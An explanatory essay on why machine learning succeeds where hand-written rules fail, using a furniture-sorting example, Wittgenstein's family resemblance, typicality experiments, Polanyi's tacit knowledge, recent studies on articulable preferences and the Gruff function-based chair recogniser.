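# Why machines that learn from examples can recognise chairs and drive cars when written rules fall short

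## Writing a program and training one

Machine learning is the part of computer science that deals with programs whose behaviour comes from examples. An ordinary program, such as one for payroll, follows instructions that a programmer could write because he or she knew each step of working out a payslip. This method fails for some tasks that people find easy. In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) list driving and image understanding among the tasks that people do routinely but do not understand well enough to write a well-defined program for them. They add that learned programs do quite well at such tasks after training on enough examples.

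There are two ways to get a computer to do a task. In the first, a person writes the steps as hand-written rules, which are explicit instructions that fix what the program does under stated conditions. In the second, a person supplies examples and a measure of error, and a search procedure looks through a set of possible programs for one with a low error. The program it finds is called a learned system.

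The hope of training programs instead of writing them is old. In a July 1959 *IBM Journal* article on how he programmed an IBM 704 to play checkers, Samuel complained that programmers still had to specify their methods "in minute and exact detail", which cost time and money. He thought learning from experience should eventually remove much of that effort. Valiant (1984) also distinguished learning from programming in *A Theory of the Learnable*, where he wrote that a machine has learned a program if it acquired the program "by any means other than explicit programming".

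### One small task, done both ways

A program must identify each of twelve imaginary pieces of furniture, six chairs and six tables, as "chair" or "table". Its only input is the height of the object's main surface above the floor, meaning the seat of a chair or the top of a table. A property that a system uses to decide, such as this height, is called a feature. The answer attached to an object is its label, and an object together with its label is an example.

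A person could write the rule by hand without looking at the twelve objects. They might reason that seats are about knee height, that tables have to clear a sitter's thighs, and that 60 cm lies comfortably between the two. The program is then a single line: if the main surface is lower than 60 cm, answer "chair"; otherwise answer "table".

To train the program instead, we keep the line but replace the number with a blank, *c*. The program answers "chair" if the main surface is lower than *c* and "table" otherwise. This blank is a parameter, a number that training adjusts. We try the possible cut-offs and count the mistakes the program makes with each one on the labelled objects. Only thirteen need trying, because moving *c* between two neighbouring heights changes none of the answers. From the lowest cut-off to the highest, the program makes 6, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 and 6 mistakes.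 Any cut-off between 48 and 52 cm gives the minimum of two mistakes, so we choose 50 cm.

| Object | Height (cm) | Label | Hand-written cut-off, 60 cm | Trained cut-off, 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low armchair | 38 | chair | chair | chair |
| Coffee table | 40 | table | chair (wrong) | chair (wrong) |
| Kitchen chair | 43 | chair | chair | chair |
| Dining chair | 45 | chair | chair | chair |
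| Folding chair | 46 | chair | chair | chair |
| Office chair | 48 | chair | chair | chair |
| Bedside table | 52 | table | chair (wrong) | table |
| Side table | 56 | table | chair (wrong) | table |
| Counter stool | 65 | chair | table (wrong) | table (wrong) |
| Writing table | 72 | table | table | table |
| Dining table | 74 | table | table | table |
| Kitchen table | 75 | table | table | table |

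Each rule gets one of two new objects wrong. The first is another bedside table, 54 cm high, which the trained rule correctly classifies as a table but the hand-written rule classifies as a chair. The second is an armchair with its seat raised to 53 cm for people who find it hard to stand up. The hand-written rule gets this one right, and the trained rule classifies it as a table. The hand-written rule fails because the person who chose 60 cm was thinking of dining tables and forgot the low ones. The trained rule fails because the twelve objects included no raised chairs, so none of them ruled out a cut-off just below 53 cm.

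Some mistakes are unavoidable with either method. Sorting the coffee table correctly requires a cut-off of 40 cm or less, but the counter stool requires one above 65 cm, so no single cut-off works for both. The mistakes come from the one-line template and its single feature, which a person chose in both methods.

The twelve objects are the training set. Their labels were known from the start, so a rule is useful only if it also does well on objects like the two new ones. Generalisation means giving right answers on inputs outside the training set. To check for it, people keep back some labelled examples, called the test set, and use them only after the search for a rule is over.

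They need to, because a perfect score on the training set is easy to get and may be worthless. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a spam filter that memorises every message a user has marked as spam and throws out only exact copies. A furniture program built like that would store the twelve heights with their labels and make no mistakes on them, but it would have no basis for labelling a chair of 44 cm. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also quantify this failure. They imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who must predict from colour and softness which papayas taste good, and they suppose that half of all papayas do. A program that repeats the known label for each papaya already tasted, and answers "not tasty" for every other, has a training error of zero but is wrong about half the papayas on the island.

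Both kinds of error have exact definitions. Write *h* for the rule, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ for the *m* training inputs and *y*₁ to *y*ₘ for their labels. The training error is the share of the training examples that the rule gets wrong:

L_S(*h*) = (number of *i* with *h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ) / *m*

For the cut-off of 50 cm this is 2/12, and for 60 cm it is 4/12. The other definition has to say where the objects come from. The training distribution, *D*, is the range of cases, with their frequencies, that the training examples come from. If *f*(*x*) is the correct label of *x*, the true error is the probability of a wrong answer on an object picked at random from *D*:

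L_D(*h*) = P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)), with *x* drawn from *D*

Nobody can calculate the true error directly, because nobody has all of *D* with its labels. A test set gives an estimate, and only for the distribution the test objects came from. If all the furniture came from ordinary flats, a good test score doesn't show how well the trained rule will work in a nursery school, where the tables are 45 cm high and the rule would classify all of them as chairs.

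### Training as a search over programs

Trying thirteen cut-offs and keeping the best is a search, and researchers have long described learning in general that way. Mitchell (1979), in *An Analysis of Generalization as a Search Problem*, treated forming a concept from examples and non-examples as a search, and compared existing programs by their search strategies. Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, breaks the set-up into parts that closely match the furniture case: a space of candidate programs (all the one-line rules with some number in the blank), a set of training examples (the twelve objects), a score (the count of mistakes) and a method for moving through the space (trying every cut-off).

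Her own example is tic-tac-toe. Someone who plays it badly can still list every possible strategy, play them all against one another and keep the one that wins most often. This person needs to know that a strategy turns the moves so far into a legal next move, but does not need to know how to win.

Trying every combination becomes impractical when there are many blanks to fill. The usual alternative is local search, which starts somewhere, makes a small change, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats. This takes far less computation, but it can stop too early. Suppose the furniture search starts with a cut-off of 70 cm, which gives three mistakes. Moving the cut-off past the next object in either direction gives four, so the search stops at 70 cm and never reaches 50 cm, which gives only two. A neural network, the kind of template behind most current systems, has far more blanks. OpenAI's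 *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes billions of adjustable connections. A refined form of local search fills them in.

In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described writing code and training a network as two ways of choosing from the space of possible programs. A programmer who writes code specifies one point in that space, while someone who trains a network specifies a region and has a computer search it. In his account, the examples take over the role of source code. When a trained system fails on a rare case, its developers add labelled examples of that case and train again, rather than looking for a faulty line. For the furniture sorter, this would mean finding more examples of armchairs with raised seats.

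Karpathy thinks training a program is worthwhile because, for a large share of real problems, collecting the data is much easier than writing the program. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* reports a later version of his contrast, in which ordinary programming automates what people can specify and training automates what they can verify. Recognising chairs is a good example, because almost anyone can check whether a photograph has been correctly labelled "chair", even if they would struggle to define one.

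The measure of error matters as much as the examples, as Samuel's checkers program shows. It rated board positions by adding up several weighted numerical terms, and in some of his experiments the machine chose the terms and adjusted their weights. Samuel himself decided that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. He therefore called the sign one of the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign set correctly, a program could learn in eight or ten hours of machine play to beat the person who wrote it.

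A good program can exist in the search space without any practical search being able to find it. Cotra cites a theorem that a large enough network can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another, but she notes that it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters. Valiant had earlier used encryption to argue that some functions that are easy to compute are not learnable. Anyone who holds the key can easily compute an encryption function, but if the code is secure, nobody can work the function out in a feasible time from messages and their encrypted forms, even when they choose the messages themselves. Someone who knows how to compute such a function can still write a program for it.

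### A learned system is still a definite procedure

A trained program follows rules just as a hand-written one does, although people sometimes describe it as doing something looser, closer to intuition. In the furniture sorter, the trained program is the same line of code as the hand-written one, with 50 in place of 60. A computer carries out both in exactly the same way, and you can't tell from the finished line whether its number came from a person's judgement or from a count of mistakes.

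A neural network of any size follows a procedure made of ordinary arithmetic. A simple one multiplies its inputs by its parameters, adds up the products, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats these steps on the results. But size affects whether anyone can read the procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that language models' strategies lie in the billions of computations they perform for every word they write, and that developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. The research field of mechanistic interpretability exists because there is an algorithm to recover. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for instance, describes training networks in a form meant to be easier to read and then, for each of a set of simple behaviours, cutting the network down to the parts that the behaviour requires.

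Training a program differs from writing one in two ways. The search fills in most of the details that a person would settle when writing a rule by hand. The examples, scored by the measure of error, also determine what the program should do, replacing a description in somebody's head or on paper. Both differences are matters of degree. Someone still decided to measure height and use a single cut-off, and Samuel still set the sign of one term. Valiant regarded many familiar ways of learning as mixtures of the two extremes. He also prevented his mathematical teacher from choosing the order of the examples, because a teacher free to do so could use them as a code to spell out the program instruction by instruction.

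### Why a rule may be missing

People may be unable to supply a written rule for three quite different reasons, and training does not help equally with all of them.

The concept may have no sharp definition. The counter stool in the table is labelled "chair", but another person could reasonably have rejected that label or wanted a third category. In that case, there is no correct rule to find. Labelling examples avoids the need for one because the labeller decides each case separately, but the trained program then adopts those decisions. The definition of true error above requires every object to have a correct label, and for stools that label is partly a matter of choice.

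People may apply a concept reliably without being able to report how. Valiant's example is recognising familiar objects such as tables. People have learned to do this but find it hard to say what algorithm they use. Merging into traffic looks similar. An experienced driver picks a gap in a second or two, but may be able to tell a learner little more than to go "when it's clear". Training suits such skills best, because people can supply examples by labelling pictures or driving the car, without having to explain how they do it.

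Finally, a definition may be clear in words but not be written in terms of the data a program receives. "Stop at a red light" is a clear rule, but the car's camera supplies an image, which for a program is an ordered list of pixels with numbers for their colours, as Cotra explains. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three colour values each contains three million numbers, and somebody has to specify which patterns among them count as a traffic light, and which of those count as a red one. In the furniture example, a person had already dealt with this difficulty by finding and measuring the main surface of each object before either program ran. Given a photograph instead, the one-line rule would have no measurement to compare with 60.

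## Why people cannot write down what a chair is

It is easy to define a chair as a seat with legs and a back, for one person. A program could check these four conditions in one line of code if somebody recorded whether each object met them. The table records this for seven objects. Its last column is a guess at what most people would say, and readers may well disagree with some entries.

| Object | Seat | Legs | Back | For one person | By the definition | In ordinary speech |
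|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining chair | yes | yes | yes | yes | chair | chair |
| Wooden throne | yes | yes | yes | yes | chair | throne, and a chair if pressed |
| Bar stool with a low back | yes | yes | yes | yes | chair | stool |
| Office chair on a single column | yes | no | yes | yes | not a chair | chair |
| Beanbag | yes | no | no | yes | not a chair | opinions differ |
| Doll's chair | yes | yes | yes | no | not a chair | chair, or a toy one |
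| Dining chair with its back snapped off | yes | yes | no | yes | not a chair | broken chair |

The definition wrongly includes bar stools and excludes office chairs. It also excludes a throne carved from a block of stone, which has no legs. Fixes create new problems. Changing "legs" to "some support from below" includes office chairs, but also car seats. Adding "or had a back when it was new" includes a chair whose back has broken off, but then the program needs to know the object's history as well as its shape. Defining a chair by its function, as something made for one person to sit and lean back in, removes the need for legs but includes bathtubs.

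### Family resemblance

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the missing condition may not exist. His example, in sections 66 to 71 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), was the word "game". He asked readers to look at actual games before assuming that they must all have something in common. Chess has a winner, but a child who throws a ball against a wall can neither win nor lose, and patience has no opponent. As we go from board games to card games to ball games, some common features disappear and others appear.

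Wittgenstein called these overlaps family resemblances, because some members of a family share a build and others a gait or an eye colour. He also compared them to a thread, which holds even though no single fibre runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein thought a word could be useful without a sharp boundary. People can draw one for a special purpose, as a shop does when it decides what to list under "chairs", but they could already use the word without it. To explain "game" to someone who doesn't know the word, we describe some games and add that these and similar things are games. In section 71 of *Philosophical Investigations*, he insisted that giving examples is a proper way to explain a word, not a substitute for a better one.

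Family resemblance rules out a short definition in which every condition is compulsory. A programmer could still use a longer rule in which many features count for different amounts, if anyone can find the features and the amounts. Suppose one object has a back and a seat at knee height, another has a back and is meant for one person, and a third is meant for one person and has a seat at knee height. No feature belongs to all three, so no list of required features will pick them out, but the rule "at least two of these three features" will. In section 67, Wittgenstein dismissed the similar idea that members of a category have the disjunction of their features in common ("this or that or the other"), because he thought it was only playing with words. That may be a fair answer to someone who wants the essence of games, but a program can use a disjunction as its rule.

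### How people sort things in experiments

Linguists and psychologists later made the measurements that Wittgenstein had not. In *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973), William Labov showed people line drawings of cup-like vessels, which varied in width relative to depth, and asked them to name each one. Nearly everyone called the narrow ones cups. As the vessels widened, more and more people said "bowl", but they did not all switch at the same width. When Labov asked people to imagine the same vessels with food in them, they began to say "bowl" at narrower widths. No cut-off based on shape alone could reproduce these answers, because the word people chose also depended on what the vessel was for.

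Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, turned Wittgenstein's idea into a number. They took twenty items from each of six categories, one of which was furniture, and had students list the attributes of each item. They then gave every attribute a weight, equal to the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the weights for each item:

score(item) = sum, over the item's attributes *a*, of the number of items in the category that have *a*

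If fifteen of the twenty pieces of furniture have legs, for instance, each of those fifteen gets fifteen points for having them. The items with high scores were the ones that other people rated as most typical. The five most typical pieces of furniture had thirteen attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, has a furniture list of this kind that begins with chair and table, later includes lamp and rug, and ends with vase. So a chair is one of the clearest examples of furniture, even though people can't agree on what counts as a chair.

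People also hesitate over whether something belongs to a category at all, which is a separate question from how typical it is. The same chapter describes a study by the psychologist James Hampton in which people only just accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just rejected sponges. There was no obvious break between members and non-members.

*Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) tested whether people agree with themselves about what belongs in a category. Students judged, yes or no, whether each word in a list belonged to a category such as "fruit" or "vehicle", then repeated the task about a month later. On borderline items, they changed their answers up to 22 per cent of the time. Still, they agreed with their own earlier answers considerably more than with one another. Each person's boundary for a category seems to be fairly steady, though not fixed, and seems to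 differ from other people's. For every item, the appendix gives the typicality rating, the share of people who departed from the majority answer, and the number who contradicted themselves.

Hampton later reanalysed these data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. The more typical an item was, the more likely people were to accept it as a member of the category. Most items lay close to a single curve with a threshold in it, but some departed from it systematically. Using further data, Hampton traced part of this departure to unfamiliar items and to associations that affect how typical a thing seems without making it a member.

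People's judgements about categories do not even follow the logic that definitions would impose. If all chairs are furniture and all car seats are chairs, then all car seats are furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, found that people accept the first two statements but reject the conclusion. They accepted general statements about categories even when they were aware of counterexamples. A program that stored "chair" as a strict subset of "furniture" would not reproduce these judgements, however well someone worded the two definitions.

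### Odd numbers have typical members too

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) raised an objection to much of this work in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*. They ran typicality experiments on categories that have exact definitions, such as odd numbers, which are whole numbers that leave a remainder of one when divided by two. Participants rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they agreed, when asked directly, that a number is either odd or not.

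Graded ratings therefore cannot show that a category lacks a definition. This undermines much of what people had concluded from the typicality results, but it doesn't affect other findings. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed their minds about borderline items a month later, which hardly anyone would do about whether 447 is odd. A defender of definitions can reply that people waver out of ignorance. Someone unsure whether a tomato is a fruit could ask a botanist, who would have a definition. That reply works for tomatoes, but no specialist can tell us whether a rug is really furniture or a beanbag really a chair. The experiments make it very likely that ordinary speakers don't sort furniture by applying a definition. They can't prove that no definition exists, because a long enough rule might fit any one person's answers.

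In the 1980s, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson reported a consensus among psychologists that most natural concepts are organised around characteristic features, which members usually have, rather than defining features, which members must have.

Categories like "chair" still reflect patterns in the world. Rosch argued in *Principles of Categorization* that people form categories to reduce the endless differences among things to a manageable number, and that the world is structured, with some attributes tending to occur together. Animals with feathers usually have wings, and objects with a flat surface at knee height and an upright panel behind it are usually strong enough to sit on. A machine that learns from examples which features occur together can therefore recognise ordinary chairs well without deciding whether a beanbag is one.

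### Knowing more than we can tell

People can't say how they recognise even a plain dining chair that everyone agrees is a chair. Knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words is usually called tacit knowledge, a phrase that comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy.

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) began with physical skills. People can ride a bicycle well with no idea, or a mistaken idea, of how they keep their balance. He explained that cyclists attend to the riding and rely on many small muscular acts without attending to them. He called the first kind of awareness focal and the second subsidiary, and he held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball, for example, misses the stroke.

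Polanyi thought recognition works in the same way. We know a familiar face at a glance, but any description we can give of it would fit millions of other people. The British police of the time helped witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and Polanyi remarked that even this served only as one clue among others. He also cited the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only in a film of him walking about.

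Polanyi considered the objection that we can teach skills, so we must be able to tell what we know. He replied that a teacher always relies on the pupil to discover something the teacher cannot tell him. We ultimately define words for external objects by pointing at examples, and the pupil must make an intelligent effort to see what the examples have in common. Wittgenstein's newcomer to games is in the same position, and so, roughly, is a program given a thousand photographs labelled "chair".

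Half a century later, the economist David Autor used this idea in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Payroll is again the easy case, because a programmer can know every step. Organising a closet is hard because it takes judgement and common sense that we understand only tacitly. Autor called the fact that we know more than we can explain "Polanyi's paradox", and he quoted Polanyi's remark that no schooling in the theory of the motor car can replace a driver's skill.

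Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. If machines had been unable to organise closets only because computing was expensive, they should be able to do it by now. But somebody still has to tell a faster machine what to compute. Autor added that computer scientists were trying to get round this problem with machines that infer our tacit rules from human examples.

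In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the economist Michael Piore points out a weakness in Autor's argument. Tacit knowledge is uncodified, but whether anybody could codify it is a separate question. Piore had watched factories install new equipment. The engineers who designed the machines handed them over to workers with less schooling, who came to understand them differently and had great trouble describing their own work. Piore compares such knowledge to a native language. Linguists can write a grammar of it, but the language outgrows the grammar, and children do not learn it from one. He thinks Autor's conclusions about what machines will never fully replace are premature, though not necessarily wrong.

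In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec addressed which abilities are hardest to program, a question Polanyi's paradox does little to answer. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, using elaborate machinery that is largely hidden from us. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he suspected that it is not all that difficult but seems harder because we are clumsy at it.

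In a column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains the same reversal without evolution. Babies recognise faces and voices long before they can reason, while AI had expert systems and chess programs long before it had competent vision. He says programmers began with the tasks for which people had explicit knowledge, and could manage the others only once the internet made labelled data plentiful. The two explanations are compatible, and it is hard to see how anyone could test Moravec's. But Kambhampati's implies that it is wasteful to make a machine rediscover what people already know explicitly. He complains of researchers who trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's cube, a puzzle with simple rules.

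### Too many conditions, or the wrong kind of rule?

One explanation for why people can't tell what they know is that there is too much of it. The sociologist Harry Collins took this view of bodily skills in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He argued that physics can in principle explain bicycle riding completely, but that humans can't compute fast enough to use the rules while riding. Polanyi had given one such rule in *Personal Knowledge* (1958): for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn that restores balance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The rule is short, but people don't learn to cycle from it. If Collins is right, a fast enough computer with sensors and motors could follow the written rules even though human riders can't.

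Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, rejects this answer. He uses the old Chinese story of Cook Ding, a legendary butcher. The right cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the thickness and wear of the blade, the width of the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle fibres, the force of the stroke and the build of the particular ox. Each of these affects the best value of the others, and they all change continuously as the blade moves. Cheng concludes that if-then rules are the wrong form for such knowledge, so nobody could write it down even with unlimited patience.

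Cheng is right that how the conditions depend on one another matters more than how many there are. Suppose we want a table that gives the wrist angle for ten possible settings of each of the other six quantities. If the six acted separately, we could look up a correction for each and add them, and the table would need sixty lines. If the effect of each depends on all the others, the table needs a line for every combination, which makes 10⁶, or a million. The result is still a very long table, as in Collins's explanation, but Cheng's point explains why it is so long.

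The stronger claim, that no written rule could do it, does not follow. A formula can relate quantities that all depend on one another, as the bicycle rule does for two such quantities. Cheng counts formulas among our discrete tools and says that discrete descriptions can only approximate a continuous reality, as mosaic tiles approximate a painting. But a trained network running on a digital computer is also discrete, because it is a finite list of instructions with rounded numbers. If being discrete were enough to make written rules fail, the network would fail too.

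Cheng also offers a proof by contradiction. If human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, a program of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist. This conclusion doesn't follow, because past expert systems contained only the rules that people managed to write after interviewing specialists. Their weakness doesn't show that rule sets nobody has written, including ones far too long for anybody to write, would also be weaker. Cheng presents no data, so the paper's case depends entirely on these arguments.

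Polanyi reports an experiment that fits neither explanation. Two psychologists, Lazarus and McCleary, briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon came to anticipate the shock when they saw a "shock syllable", but when questioned they picked out the wrong syllables. The rule was a short list of discrete syllables that anyone could have copied from the experimenters' notes, yet people had learned it without being able to say what it was. Polanyi accepts that others can sometimes identify what a person knows but cannot tell. He says that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts behind a skill, but that the person still knew how to perform them without being able to say what they were.

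Two things seem to stop people from writing down what a chair is. They cannot observe the steps by which they recognise one, and even if they could, the rule would be very long. It would have to start from pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, so the quantities depend on one another as they do in the wrist-angle table.

### Two attempts to measure what words leave out

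The arguments above depend on how much of their judgement people can put into words, and two studies from 2026 try to measure this. Both use text and neither tests photographs or driving, so they apply to chairs and traffic only by analogy.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered 2.8 million texts that people had judged as part of their normal work or reading. For example, editors had put an article on the home page, programmers had accepted a change to their code, or readers had voted for a joke. The researchers used these texts to make 42 tasks in seven fields. In each task, a model must predict from a text whether people favoured it.

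They compared three predictors:

- **Programs only.** Each program checks something definite, such as whether a code change makes failing tests pass.
- **Programs and words.** This predictor adds criteria stated in plain language, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. A language model scores each text on each criterion.
- **The full model.** This is a language model trained on the texts together with people's choices. It can also see the scores on the criteria.

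If the full model predicts better than programs and words together, it has picked up something from the choices that the stated criteria miss. The measure of success is the probability that a predictor ranks a favoured text above one that people passed over, so guessing scores 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that words and programs capture is then

share = (score of programs and words − 0.5) / (score of the full model − 0.5)

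On votes for short stories in a Reddit forum, programs and words scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, programs and words achieved about 57 per cent of the full model's gain (0.165/0.292).

Across whole fields, Spangher and colleagues put the share at 85 per cent or more for programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent for humour, fiction and academic peer review. Single tasks vary more than this suggests, and some in mathematics and programming leave as much as 26 and 28 per cent uncaptured. Programs without any criteria in words captured between 13 and 80 per cent. Some results for single tasks are these:

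| What the model must predict | Share that programs and words capture |
|---|---|
| Stories on curated best-of lists | all of it |
| Votes for jokes | about 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| How often others cite a paper | 58% |
| Votes for short stories | 57% |

The results for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest things to put into words. Criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal accounted for most of the success with jokes. In mathematics, surprisingly, checks of formal correctness hardly predicted which answers people accepted on a forum. Those checks scored 0.55 at best, while criteria in words scored about 0.65. People apparently wanted a clear argument as well as a correct one.

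The shares also depended on who was judging. Expert curators' choices were the easiest to capture in words, and crowd votes were the hardest. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people behind each decision (a rank correlation of 0.46). This correlation is consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group shares and keeps revising, but it does not test the idea directly.

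The researchers spent much of the study ruling out mundane explanations for the gap. One was that they had missed some criteria. They used several automatic methods to propose criteria, and estimated how much undiscovered ones could add from how often new proposals still turned up, much as ecologists estimate unseen species. For the short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that it would level off at 0.668. Better wording of the criteria and better judges did not close the gap either.

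The other danger is that the full model does well by using cues that have nothing to do with quality. A story posted at a busy hour may get more votes, and the model may be able to infer the hour from the text. Horror prompts may attract both first-person stories and votes, so the model may treat "I" as a sign of quality. The researchers scrambled texts to see whether the full model could still predict the outcome, compared texts within a single genre or length, and asked a language model whether each suspicious feature reflected the work or its circumstances. To test these checks, they planted false cues, including a footnote mark on 55 per cent of the favoured jokes and 15 per cent of the others, and their procedure found every one. They then removed or corrected for the spurious cues. On the short stories, this lowered the full model's score by about 0.05, and they estimated that 34 to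 43 per cent of the shared preference could not be put into words.

The researchers warn that such a gap is not proof of tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They define it by the failure of stated criteria to match a trained model, and they can only rule out other explanations one at a time. The criteria came from language models or from a set of 53,413 that other work had extracted from guidance and community rules. No specialist wrote any for the study, so an experienced editor might have supplied what was missing. The criteria were also compared with one particular model of modest size. A better model might find more patterns in the editors' choices, which would make the share captured by written criteria look smaller. The percentages are best used to compare tasks under one method, and they don't measure how much of an editor's judgement can't be put into words.

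Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked whether an outsider could put into words what experts do but do not say. They used conversations from online mathematics lessons in which a primary-school child makes a mistake and a tutor replies. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and distilled their reasoning into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it write its own guide to how experts respond. The guide had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort before anything else.

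In one experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to new mistakes, then graded the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human they sounded. Replies written with the guide drawn from conversations scored about a quarter of a point higher than those written with the experts' guide. In the other experiment, people who had never tutored mathematics read one of the guides and wrote replies themselves. Without a guide, they scored an average of 0.84 points below the experts. With the experts' guide, the gap was 0.43 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and with the guide drawn from conversations it disappeared (−0.09).

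Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since the experts' behaviour revealed something that their interviews had not, but the details weaken that case. Nearly all the advantage among the novices was in the caring score, and their replies were not measurably more useful. The experts' guide lists encouragement as one option in menus of about ten, while the other guide makes it the first step, and around 60 per cent of the replies written with that guide opened with a phrase like "Good try". So the difference may lie in how the two guides were laid out. The experts could surely have said "praise the effort first" if asked for advice for beginners.

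Two further checks support the same conclusion. General tips on handling wrong answers, taken from university teaching pages, scored about as well overall as the guide based on conversations, although they produced less useful replies. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, guides that the models wrote without seeing any conversations did not score significantly worse than guides based on conversations. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of the replies. Their overall ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a rank correlation of 0.71), but the agreement on usefulness was only 0.54. GPT-4o graded the replies it wrote with the conversation guide above those of the expert tutors, which may mean that it favours encouragement more than the experts do.

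## What happened when experts wrote the rules

One of the most careful attempts to write such rules concerned chairs. In 1991, Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer of the University of South Florida described a program, known as Gruff, that decides whether an object is a chair and, if so, what kind. Bowyer's *Object Recognition Based on Functionality*, a list of the group's papers, describes it as the first working system, to the pair's knowledge, to define a category of objects purely by function.

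A popular approach at the time was to give a program an exact geometric model of every object it had to recognise, so each new design required another model. Stark and Bowyer defined chairs by function instead of storing their shapes. A conventional chair had to provide a surface to sit on and stay upright. A straight-back chair also had to support the sitter's back, and an armchair had to support the arms as well. Legs were not part of the definition, so an office chair on a single column could qualify.

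The program starts from a complete description of the object's surface, made with design software, rather than from photographs. The description lists every flat face and the coordinates of every corner in real units, so the program doesn't have to find the object among millions of pixel values.

### From surfaces to a score

Gruff uses five kinds of test: dimensions, relative orientation, stability, proximity and clearance. Given an armchair, it works through them roughly as follows.

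1. It looks for surfaces large enough to sit on but too small to be a table top. The seat, the underside of the seat and the back all qualify.
2. It turns the chair so that each of these surfaces in turn lies parallel to the ground, and checks the height. Nothing holds the back at sitting height when it lies flat, so the back drops out.
3. It checks for free space above the surface and in front of it, where the sitter's body and legs would go.
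4. It finds the points where the chair touches the ground and draws the tightest outline around them that has no inward bends. The chair is stable if its centre of mass lies above the area inside. The program then adds a sitter's weight at various points on the seat and checks again. The underside fails here, which leaves only the seat.
5. It looks for a surface roughly at right angles to the seat, above it, close to it and centred on it, to serve as the back. Arm rests have to lie parallel to the seat, at its sides.

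Some of these tests give only a yes or a no. Others give a score between 0 and 1, because a seat can be a little too high without being useless. Each graded test has four numbers. The score is 1 between the middle two, 0 outside the outer two, and changes in a straight line in between. If the four numbers for height are *z*₁, *n*₁, *n*₂ and *z*₂, a surface at a height *h* between *n*₂ and *z*₂ gets

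score = (*z*₂ − *h*) / (*z*₂ − *n*₂)

*Learning Membership Functions in a Function-Based Object Recognition System*, by Woods, Cook and colleagues, gives the numbers that the designers set by hand. For height they are 0.275, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1 metres, and for area about 0.058, 0.135, 0.22 and 0.547 square metres. The program multiplies the scores, so a single zero rules an object out. The table applies these two ranges to some of the furniture from the one-line sorter. The areas are invented, and all five objects are assumed to pass the other tests.

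| Object | Height (m) | Height score | Area (m²) | Area score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining chair | 0.45 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| Counter stool | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Coffee table | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Dining table | 0.74 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedside table | 0.52 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |

No single height cut-off could classify both the coffee table and the counter stool correctly. Adding area to the rule solves that, but the bedside table then fits the criteria for a chair perfectly.

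A back or arms can only raise the score. If an object scores *a* as a conventional chair and *b* for back support, its score as a straight-back chair is

*a* + *b* − *ab*

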